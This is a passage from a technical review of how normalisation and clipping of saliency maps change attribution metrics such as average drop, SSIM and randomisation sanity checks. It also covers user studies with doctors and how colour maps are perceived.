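| Min-max | 21% | 0.97 |
| Clipped at 4, then max | 28% | 0.21 |
| Clipped at 4, then min-max | 90% | 0.90 |

The same raw scores can therefore make a method look poor or excellent at finding the object, depending on how the map was processed. Values of this share from two papers are comparable only if both papers processed their maps in the same way.

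Several eye-tracking scores divide the map by its sum and treat the result as probabilities. Min-max normalisation beforehand is risky because it gives the lowest-scoring pixels a probability of zero. One such score, information gain, adds up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities at the places people looked and compares the total with a simple baseline. A glance at a background pixel in the 100-pixel map contributes $\log_2(1/226)$, or −7.8 bits. After min-max normalisation, the same glance contributes −52 bits, and the penalty is finite only because the benchmark's code includes a tiny constant, $2^{-52}$. Bylinskii and colleagues note that adding a small value to the whole map can drastically improve this score.

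### Scores that use the map as a mask

Average drop multiplies each pixel of the picture by its normalised score and gives the result to the classifier. If $y_k$ is the class probability for picture $k$ and $o_k$ the probability for the masked version, the average drop over $K$ pictures is

$$\frac{100}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\max(0,\; y_k - o_k)}{y_k}$$

The normalisation determines how much of the picture gets through, so a low value may not show that the map kept the pixels that matter, as it is meant to. The table uses a hypothetical classifier whose confidence is proportional to the brightness of the object pixels.

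| Map and processing | Background brightness | Object brightness | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier of 100, max | 1% | 4% | 96% |
| Outlier of 100, min-max | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Outlier of 100, clipped at 4, then max | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Outlier of −100, min-max | 97% | 100% | 0% |

If a map has no negative scores, clipping it before max normalisation never reduces how much of the image it lets through as a mask. A score $s_i$ below the cut-off $c$ becomes $s_i/c$, which is at least $s_i/M$ because $c$ is no larger than the maximum $M$. Scores above the cut-off become 1. A classifier may still lose confidence, because clipping also brightens distracting background.

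In the last row, the drop is zero only because the map barely changes the picture. Fake-CAM is an extreme case of this. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* reports an average drop of 0.15% for Fake-CAM in one of its tests, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM. Min-max normalisation would turn a flat map with a single low outlier in the top left corner into Fake-CAM.

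Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, combine a network's feature maps using weights that they choose separately for each picture, so as to maximise the class score of the masked picture. As the Zhang and colleagues poster explains, they normalise the map before multiplying, so the normalisation is part of what the method optimises. Torres Figueroa, one of the inventors, gives these results for a vision transformer, in percent:

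| Method | Average drop | Average gain | Attribution in the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.3 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 69.4 | 2.5 | 31.0 |
| Score-CAM | 32.0 | 6.2 | 33.1 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.6 | 18.0 | 28.7 |

Unlike average drop, average gain distinguishes Opti-CAM from a useless map. It measures how far the masked picture raises the probability, as a share of the largest possible rise, and a mask that changes almost nothing cannot raise it much. However, Opti-CAM has a built-in advantage on this measure because it directly maximises the class score of the masked picture. Its maps put no more attribution on the object than a nearly uniform map does (last column). Zhang and colleagues conclude that good localisation and good scores on classifier-based tests do not necessarily go together.

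Mask scores and order-based scores can disagree about which method is better. In *Abs-CAM* (2022), Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Grad-CAM on average drop, a mask score, with 40.8% against 41.5% (lower is better). But Grad-CAM did better on both order-based tests, with 0.463 against 0.448 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.111 against 0.118 on deletion (lower is better). The methods' raw maps also differ, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of normalisation.

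The problem also affects comparisons between networks. *Spatial Cross-Attention Improves Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2022) uses average drop to compare networks trained in different ways. If one network's maps contain more outliers, its masked images are darker, so it can score worse than another network that relies on the same parts of the image.

### Scores that compare two maps pixel by pixel

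Suppose two maps differ in only one pixel, which scores 4 in the first map and 100 in the second. In both maps, the other 99 pixels score 1 if they are background and 4 if they are part of the object. After max normalisation, the pixel that differed is 1 in both maps, but the background is 0.25 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and the object is 1 in the first and 0.04 in the second. The mean squared error between the normalised maps is 0.13, and all of it comes from pixels whose raw scores were equal.

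Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to max normalisation when comparing maps because the maximum is an unstable statistic. If scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50,176 is about 4.2 above. Across maps with 50,176 scores, the maximum typically varies by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the 99th percentile by only about 0.02. Real scores are not independent, and their extremes are often larger, but the maximum is still unstable.

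Binder and colleagues instead divide by the root mean square:

$$d_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j^2}}$$

This keeps zero at zero, which they wanted because zero means "no contribution" in the methods they compared. It reduces an outlier's influence without removing it. When the hundredth pixel rises from 4 to 100, the object's value shrinks by a factor of 6.4 instead of 25. They add that a scale suited to the human eye may not suit a comparison of distances.

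Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of two maps. If two patches have means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$, variances $v_a$ and $v_b$, and covariance $v_{ab}$, their SSIM is

$$\frac{(C_1 + 2\bar{a}\bar{b})\,(C_2 + 2v_{ab})}{(C_1 + \bar{a}^2 + \bar{b}^2)\,(C_2 + v_a + v_b)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on the range of the scale. For a range from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. Suppose two patches are each half background and half object, in unrelated arrangements with zero covariance. Without an outlier, max normalisation puts the two levels at 0.25 and 1, and the SSIM is 0.003. An outlier of 100 elsewhere in both maps moves the levels to 0.01 and 0.04. The variances are then smaller than $C_2$, so the SSIM rises to 0.67 even though the patches are still unrelated.

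### The dispute over randomised networks

These details matter in a long-running dispute about whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. A map that stays the same does not depend on the weights, so it cannot help anyone debug the network.

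The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same. The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. Its maps still looked similar after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of their absolute values remained high, but the correlation of their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

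The reply by Sundararajan and Taly to an earlier version of this work had blamed absolute values and black pixels. A short calculation shows how strong the effect of black pixels is. If a share $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation of two large maps is about

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

Two non-negative maps that have nothing in common except their zero pixels have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero. The correlation rises to 0.98 when 80% are zero, which is about the share of black pixels in an image of a handwritten digit.

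The correlation was still about 0.4 without those pixels. Sundararajan and Taly traced this to the way integrated gradients multiplies by pixel values. When the weights are random, the map is roughly the picture multiplied by random numbers, and two such maps had an average correlation of 0.424 because they shared the picture. Adebayo and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by multiplying pictures by random vectors and finding that the structure of the picture dominated the result.

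Rescaling doesn't explain any of these rank correlations, because it kept the order and signs of the values in each map. According to Binder and colleagues, Adebayo's team divided each map by its largest absolute value. It does explain why the maps for random networks looked as strong as the original. Sundararajan and Taly had printed the total of each integrated-gradients map below its heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that scaling to a range of −1 to 1 hides this total, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the pictures.

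Normalisation also cannot explain why guided backpropagation failed, since its maps kept nearly the same pattern. Adebayo and colleagues point to the network's architecture. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this changes at edges, so the map outlines the objects even when the weights are random.

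The SSIM results are harder to judge. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing random masks with the gradient maps for 50 pictures and found similarities close to zero. But random masks have widely spread values, so this check does not cover cases where outliers have compressed the values in both maps.

Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should change when the network does, but reject ranking methods by the size of the change. They compared the randomisation test with a faithfulness test on 1,000 photographs. The faithfulness test blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better on the faithfulness test. Dividing by the maximum did not cause the poor randomisation result, because they had normalised by the root mean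 square instead.

Binder and colleagues give two other reasons for the conflict. The first is that noise lowers the similarity between maps. A method that produced a new random map every time would do extremely well in the randomisation test, though it would explain nothing. They prove this for SSIM, rank correlation and squared error, and no choice of normalisation prevents it.

Second, randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. In one network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. Strongly active units in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing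 more under random weights. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to detect whether a map responds to randomisation at all.

A newer paper, *Playing the network backward*, describes an attribution as a distribution over paths from the output back to the input. It compares the trained and randomised networks by measuring the distance between their distributions instead of comparing heatmaps. This distance separated the two networks even where their heatmaps looked alike, because adding up the paths for each pixel had discarded the information that distinguished them.

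### Two protocols from 2026

The absolute values and min-max normalisation that Nishankar and colleagues used in their August 2026 benchmark affect its scores in different ways.

| Score | Absolute values | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation and estimate | Can change it | No effect |
| Pointing game | Can change it | No effect |
| Energy-based pointing game | Can change it | Changes it unless the smallest value is zero |
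| Sparseness | Usually no effect | Changes it unless the smallest value is zero |
| Max-sensitivity | Can change it | Changes it |

The two faithfulness scores correlate the attribution of removed pixels with the fall in the model's output. Min-max normalisation does not affect them if each step removes the same number of pixels. Nishankar and colleagues found that faithfulness correlation hardly distinguished between attribution methods. Min-max normalisation cannot be the cause, but taking absolute values might have contributed, because it treats pixels that lower the class score as if they raised it.

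Scaling is more likely to affect Nishankar and colleagues' robustness results. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in a map when the input changes slightly. If the outlier in the 100-pixel map falls from 100 to 50, the raw map changes by 49% of its overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared scores. After min-max normalisation, the change is only 9%, because the outlier is scaled to 1 both times. Nishankar and colleagues report that CAM methods were unstable on some transformers, while attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, was consistently stable. Repeating the test with another normalisation would show how much this difference depends on the scale.

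*Playing the network backward* uses max-absolute normalisation. Its main localisation score is a share of the attribution, so the divisor cancels out. On a vision transformer, one version of its method scored 0.711 and another 0.624. Dividing by a percentile without clipping would have given the same scores.

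## What do people see and prefer in clipped and unclipped maps?

In a 2019 study, Sundararajan and colleagues asked five eye doctors to compare clipped and unclipped heatmaps. The doctors examined photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and the heatmaps used integrated gradients to explain a neural network's diagnosis. Both versions used the same attribution scores. The unclipped version scaled them linearly, while the clipped version capped them at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th percentile to zero.

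Two of the five doctors judged each of 87 photographs. They first saw the photograph alone and graded the disease on a five-step scale, or marked the photograph as ungradable. They then saw the two heatmaps side by side, in random order, and each chose the one that better supported the evaluation. They could also give reasons and change their diagnosis.

The doctors chose the plain heatmap about twice as often as the clipped one. The plain heatmap missed important features more often than the clipped one but highlighted irrelevant features less often. When the doctors preferred the clipped heatmap, it was mostly because the plain one had missed something. Both chose the clipped version for the photograph of severe disease described earlier. But once a heatmap showed the essential features, they saw no benefit in more highlighting.

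In a second comparison, on 51 photographs, the doctors chose between the clipped heatmap and outlines. To make the outlines, a program filled small holes in the highlighted areas, removed stray specks and drew borders around the connected regions with the most attribution, leaving the photograph visible inside them. The doctors preferred the outlines, again by about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often. Doctors cited missed features in 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines. Removing the specks may have erased some small lesions. The doctors never compared the outlines with the plain heatmap, for lack of time.

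### Why did the doctors prefer the plain heatmap?

Sundararajan and colleagues blame their aggressive clipping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test a milder setting.

They also changed two cut-offs at once. Setting low scores to zero cannot brighten anything, so the extra irrelevant highlights must have come from the upper cut-off. Whether the lower cut-off made the heatmaps better or worse is unknown. Testing two more versions, each with only one of the cut-offs, would have separated the effects.

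The order of the steps may have favoured the plain heatmap too. The doctors had already graded the photograph, so they would tend to judge a heatmap by whether it matched their own findings. However, a feature can be irrelevant to the disease and still matter to the network. A doctor has good reason to dislike a highlight on the notch mentioned earlier, but a developer needs to see it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a highlight that seems irrelevant could mark a real sign of disease that doctors have not learned to use.

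The study also does not show which heatmap leads to better diagnoses. Sundararajan and colleagues say that measuring doctors' accuracy with each heatmap would have been ideal, and that they used preference as a substitute. They chose a task in which doctors could easily find all the relevant signs themselves, to reduce the risk that the heatmap would sway the doctors' judgement. This also left little room for a heatmap to help. The paper does not report how many doctors changed a diagnosis.

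Another weakness is that only five doctors took part. They made 174 judgements, two on each of 87 photographs. If these were all independent, a two-to-one result would put the true preference for the plain heatmap between about 60% and 74%. The paper's error bars rest on this assumption, but each doctor made about 35 of the judgements. If two of the five always chose the plain heatmap and the other three chose at random, the plain heatmap would win about 70% of the time. The result is good evidence of what these five doctors preferred, but five is too few to show much about doctors in general.

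### Which maps do people accept as a match?

The 2023 experiment by Zhao and colleagues had more participants (90 people, mostly without a background in AI) and a simpler task. Participants judged whether a map matched an object in a photograph. The researchers told them that a good map should cover most of the object, include little else and highlight the object's most characteristic parts. They deliberately chose maps that matched imperfectly.

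Each of the 90 participants saw only one type of display. Thirty saw masks, which show only the area above a threshold, 30 saw contour lines at five levels, and 30 saw heatmaps that ran from dark colours through red to yellow. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different settings and selected all the versions that captured the object, or none.

The heatmap versions differed in their lower and upper cut-offs. Scores at or below the lower cut-off got the darkest colour, and scores at or above the upper cut-off got the brightest. This clips the map at both ends, with cut-offs set as fractions of the map's range instead of percentiles.

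People tolerated extra highlighting more than missing parts, although the instructions asked them to consider both. They accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much, and 2.41 when it covered too little. For maps that covered too much, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

Contours and heatmaps also made people more responsive than masks did to how well a map fitted the object. Zhao and colleagues measured fit as the overlap between map and object, from 0 to 1. When the overlap rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant. People probably responded less to fit with masks because a mask shows every selected pixel as equally strong, while contours and heatmaps let them discount weakly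 highlighted areas. Heavy clipping removes some of the same information, because it gives strong and moderate scores the same colour.

People tolerate maps that cover too much better than maps that cover too little, which could favour clipping. Zhao and colleagues sorted the maps by the area above the midpoint between the smallest and largest scores. If the outlier in the 100-pixel map lies on the object, the midpoint is 50.5 and only the outlier exceeds it, so the map covers too little. After clipping at 4, the midpoint is 2.5 and the whole object exceeds it. In a real map, where scores fall off gradually, clipping at an even lower score would spread the bright area beyond the object. People might accept such a map more readily even though the underlying scores had not changed.

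The eye doctors, by contrast, disliked the extra highlighting. The tasks differ enough to explain this. Zhao and colleagues' participants matched one blurry patch to one large, outlined object. The doctors were looking for many small lesions, and every irrelevant highlight is another possible lesion to check.

### People choose the setting that makes the map fit

Low cut-offs enlarge the highlighted area and high ones shrink it. Zhao and colleagues also found that people preferred low cut-offs when a map covered too little and high cut-offs when it covered too much. In heatmaps, the lower cut-off had the strongest influence on which settings people accepted. Widening or narrowing the range around the same middle score made little difference, so contrast mattered less than which score got the middle colour.

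Adjustable heatmaps can mislead their users. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a slider for doctors, and Zhao and colleagues built a prototype for designers that has a slider and predicts how many people will accept each setting. A user who moves the slider until the map fits the object learns which setting looks right, but not whether the network used the object. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that tuning a display for agreement between person and model would encourage confirmation bias. A slider is safer if the user starts from a fixed setting and looks at the whole range before drawing a conclusion.

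People agreed more with maps whose scores were close to two levels, especially when those maps covered too much. This does not prove that strong clipping makes a map more persuasive. A mask is the extreme case of clipping, with both cut-offs at the same score, and people did not agree more with masks than with heatmaps. The researchers also measured how close the original scores were to two levels before applying any cut-offs. A map with nearly two levels looks much the same at most settings, so a person who accepts one of the nine versions will probably accept several. That would raise the count even if no single version were more convincing.

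Zhao and colleagues used only Grad-CAM maps and did not select maps with outliers, so their results may not carry over to pixel-level maps in which a few extreme scores darken everything else. They also did not test whether participants understood the network better.

### How the colour map interacts with compression

A colour map can make a compressed range easier or harder to see. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, express the visible change at a point $x$ in a picture as

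$$T(x) = v(d(x))\,\lVert\nabla d(x)\rVert$$

Here $d(x)$ is the displayed score, $\nabla d(x)$ is how steeply it changes across the picture, and $v$ is how quickly the perceived colour changes with the score at that value. When an outlier raises the maximum from 4 to 100, max normalisation makes all the other slopes 25 times shallower. The colour map would have to change 25 times as fast at low scores to compensate.

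No ordinary colour map does this, but some change faster at the low end than others. Duan and colleagues ranked eight colour maps, first without regard to any data and then on several datasets. One multicoloured map came second in the general ranking for how well people can tell its colours apart, but fell considerably when most of the data lay in a narrow range. A colour map's general reputation is therefore a poor guide for a compressed heatmap, where nearly all pixels use only a few of its colours.

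The table compares a grey scale with jet, which runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. It gives the predicted lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), of the background and the object in the 100-pixel map.

| Processing | Grey: background, object | Jet: background, object |
|---|---|---|
| Max normalisation | 1, 3 | 15, 20 |
| Clipped at 4, then max | 27, 100 | 55, 25 |

In the compressed map, jet separates the object from the background slightly better than grey does, because it starts at dark blue instead of black. But after clipping, the object is dark red and the background is a lighter blue, so the object would look weaker than its surroundings in a black-and-white print.

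Jet can also hide the outlier itself. Its dark red has a lightness of 25, close to that of the dark blue around it, so only the hue makes it stand out. Kovesi (2015) explains in *Good Colour Maps* that people see fine detail mainly through differences in lightness. They lose much of their ability to tell hues apart in areas smaller than about half a degree of vision, or 5 mm on a screen 60 cm away, which is far larger than a single pixel.

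Kovesi tested colour maps on a pattern of ripples, each as high as 10% of the data range. Some commercial colour maps hid the ripples in places because neighbouring colours looked too similar. The background and object in the compressed 100-pixel map differ by only 3% of the range, so they are even easier to lose. Kovesi suggests limiting lightness to between 10 and 95 because screens and printers often reproduce the extremes poorly. This helps with dark areas, but if lightness rises evenly over that range, the background and object still differ by about 2.5 points of lightness. Clipping makes a much larger difference than any choice among evenly graded colour maps.

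Rainbow colour maps also create edges that are not in the scores. Borland and Taylor (2007), in *Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful*, note that large parts of the rainbow have nearly constant lightness, and that changes are visible only where one colour meets the next. A smooth Grad-CAM patch can therefore look like a set of rings. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, found that jet can misrepresent differences by more than 7% of the displayed range. They also note that yellow attracts the eye most, although it is at neither the top nor the middle of the scale.

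Clipping moves these false edges. In the jet colour map, yellow marks scores at about 65% of the maximum. If an outlier sets the maximum at 100, yellow marks scores near 65, but after clipping at 4 it marks scores near 2.6. A viewer who takes the yellow ring for the boundary of the important region will see that boundary move whenever the cut-off changes.

*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (2024) argues that designers can avoid the uneven lightness of classic rainbow colour maps, and that distinct hues at key values can work like marks on a ruler. Those hues could help a reader match a pixel to a score on the colour bar. A colour map with steadily rising lightness is safer for showing the shape of a highlighted region.

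When a signed map uses a blue-white-red colour scale, lightness rises towards white and then falls again. Kovesi warns that this can create a false feature at zero, while weak positive and negative scores are hard to tell apart because they look about equally light. An outlier pushes nearly all scores into this near-white part of the scale. Kovesi's alternative runs from dark blue through grey to light yellow, so lightness keeps rising through zero.

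### Do display choices change how well people perform?

People's preferences among maps often don't match how well they perform with them. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The maps often increased people's trust in the AI without improving their results, and more studies found no effect on performance than found a benefit. Only two of the studies changed how a map looked while keeping the attribution method the same. In one of them, people performed the same whether the map was shown as a heatmap or as a blurred picture.

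In the other study, *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024), 16 doctors looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays with the help of an AI. Eight doctors saw conventional heatmaps in red and blue. The other eight saw heatmaps whose colour showed the AI's diagnosis, red for a fracture and blue for none, with stronger colour for more important pixels. The doctors with conventional heatmaps were 4.9 percentage points more accurate, but they read the AI's diagnosis as text, so the difference may come from the text rather than the colours.

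Each doctor also saw fine and coarse Grad-CAM maps, taken from different layers of the network. Accuracy was 4.1 points higher with the fine maps, and this advantage grew to 13.4 points when the AI reported a fracture. These figures are less certain than they look, because Famiglini and colleagues enlarged their sample by resampling the results of the same 16 doctors. Their 95% confidence interval for the overall advantage, 4.5 to 5.9 points, does not contain the measured 4.1.

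Labarta and colleagues found no effect of the colour map on accuracy, but the 78 participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than the others and found the task harder. The two groups also differed in how efficient they felt, even with Cividis, a colour map designed for colour-blind people. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the difference was 0.25 with blue-white-red, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm, a softer blue-to-red map. Designers therefore need to test an accessible colour map on the people it is meant for.

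None of these studies isolates the effect of clipping. Famiglini and colleagues changed the colours and the layer, while Labarta and colleagues changed only the colours. The eye doctors saw maps in which two cut-offs changed together, and they stated only a preference. It is still unknown whether an upper cut-off alone makes people better or worse at judging a model.

A test of that would need to include healthy patients. Müller describes a study by Sayres and colleagues in which saliency maps improved doctors' accuracy when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. Clipping could make this worse if software scales each map separately, because it would also brighten the weak scores in a healthy eye, which a doctor may take for lesions.
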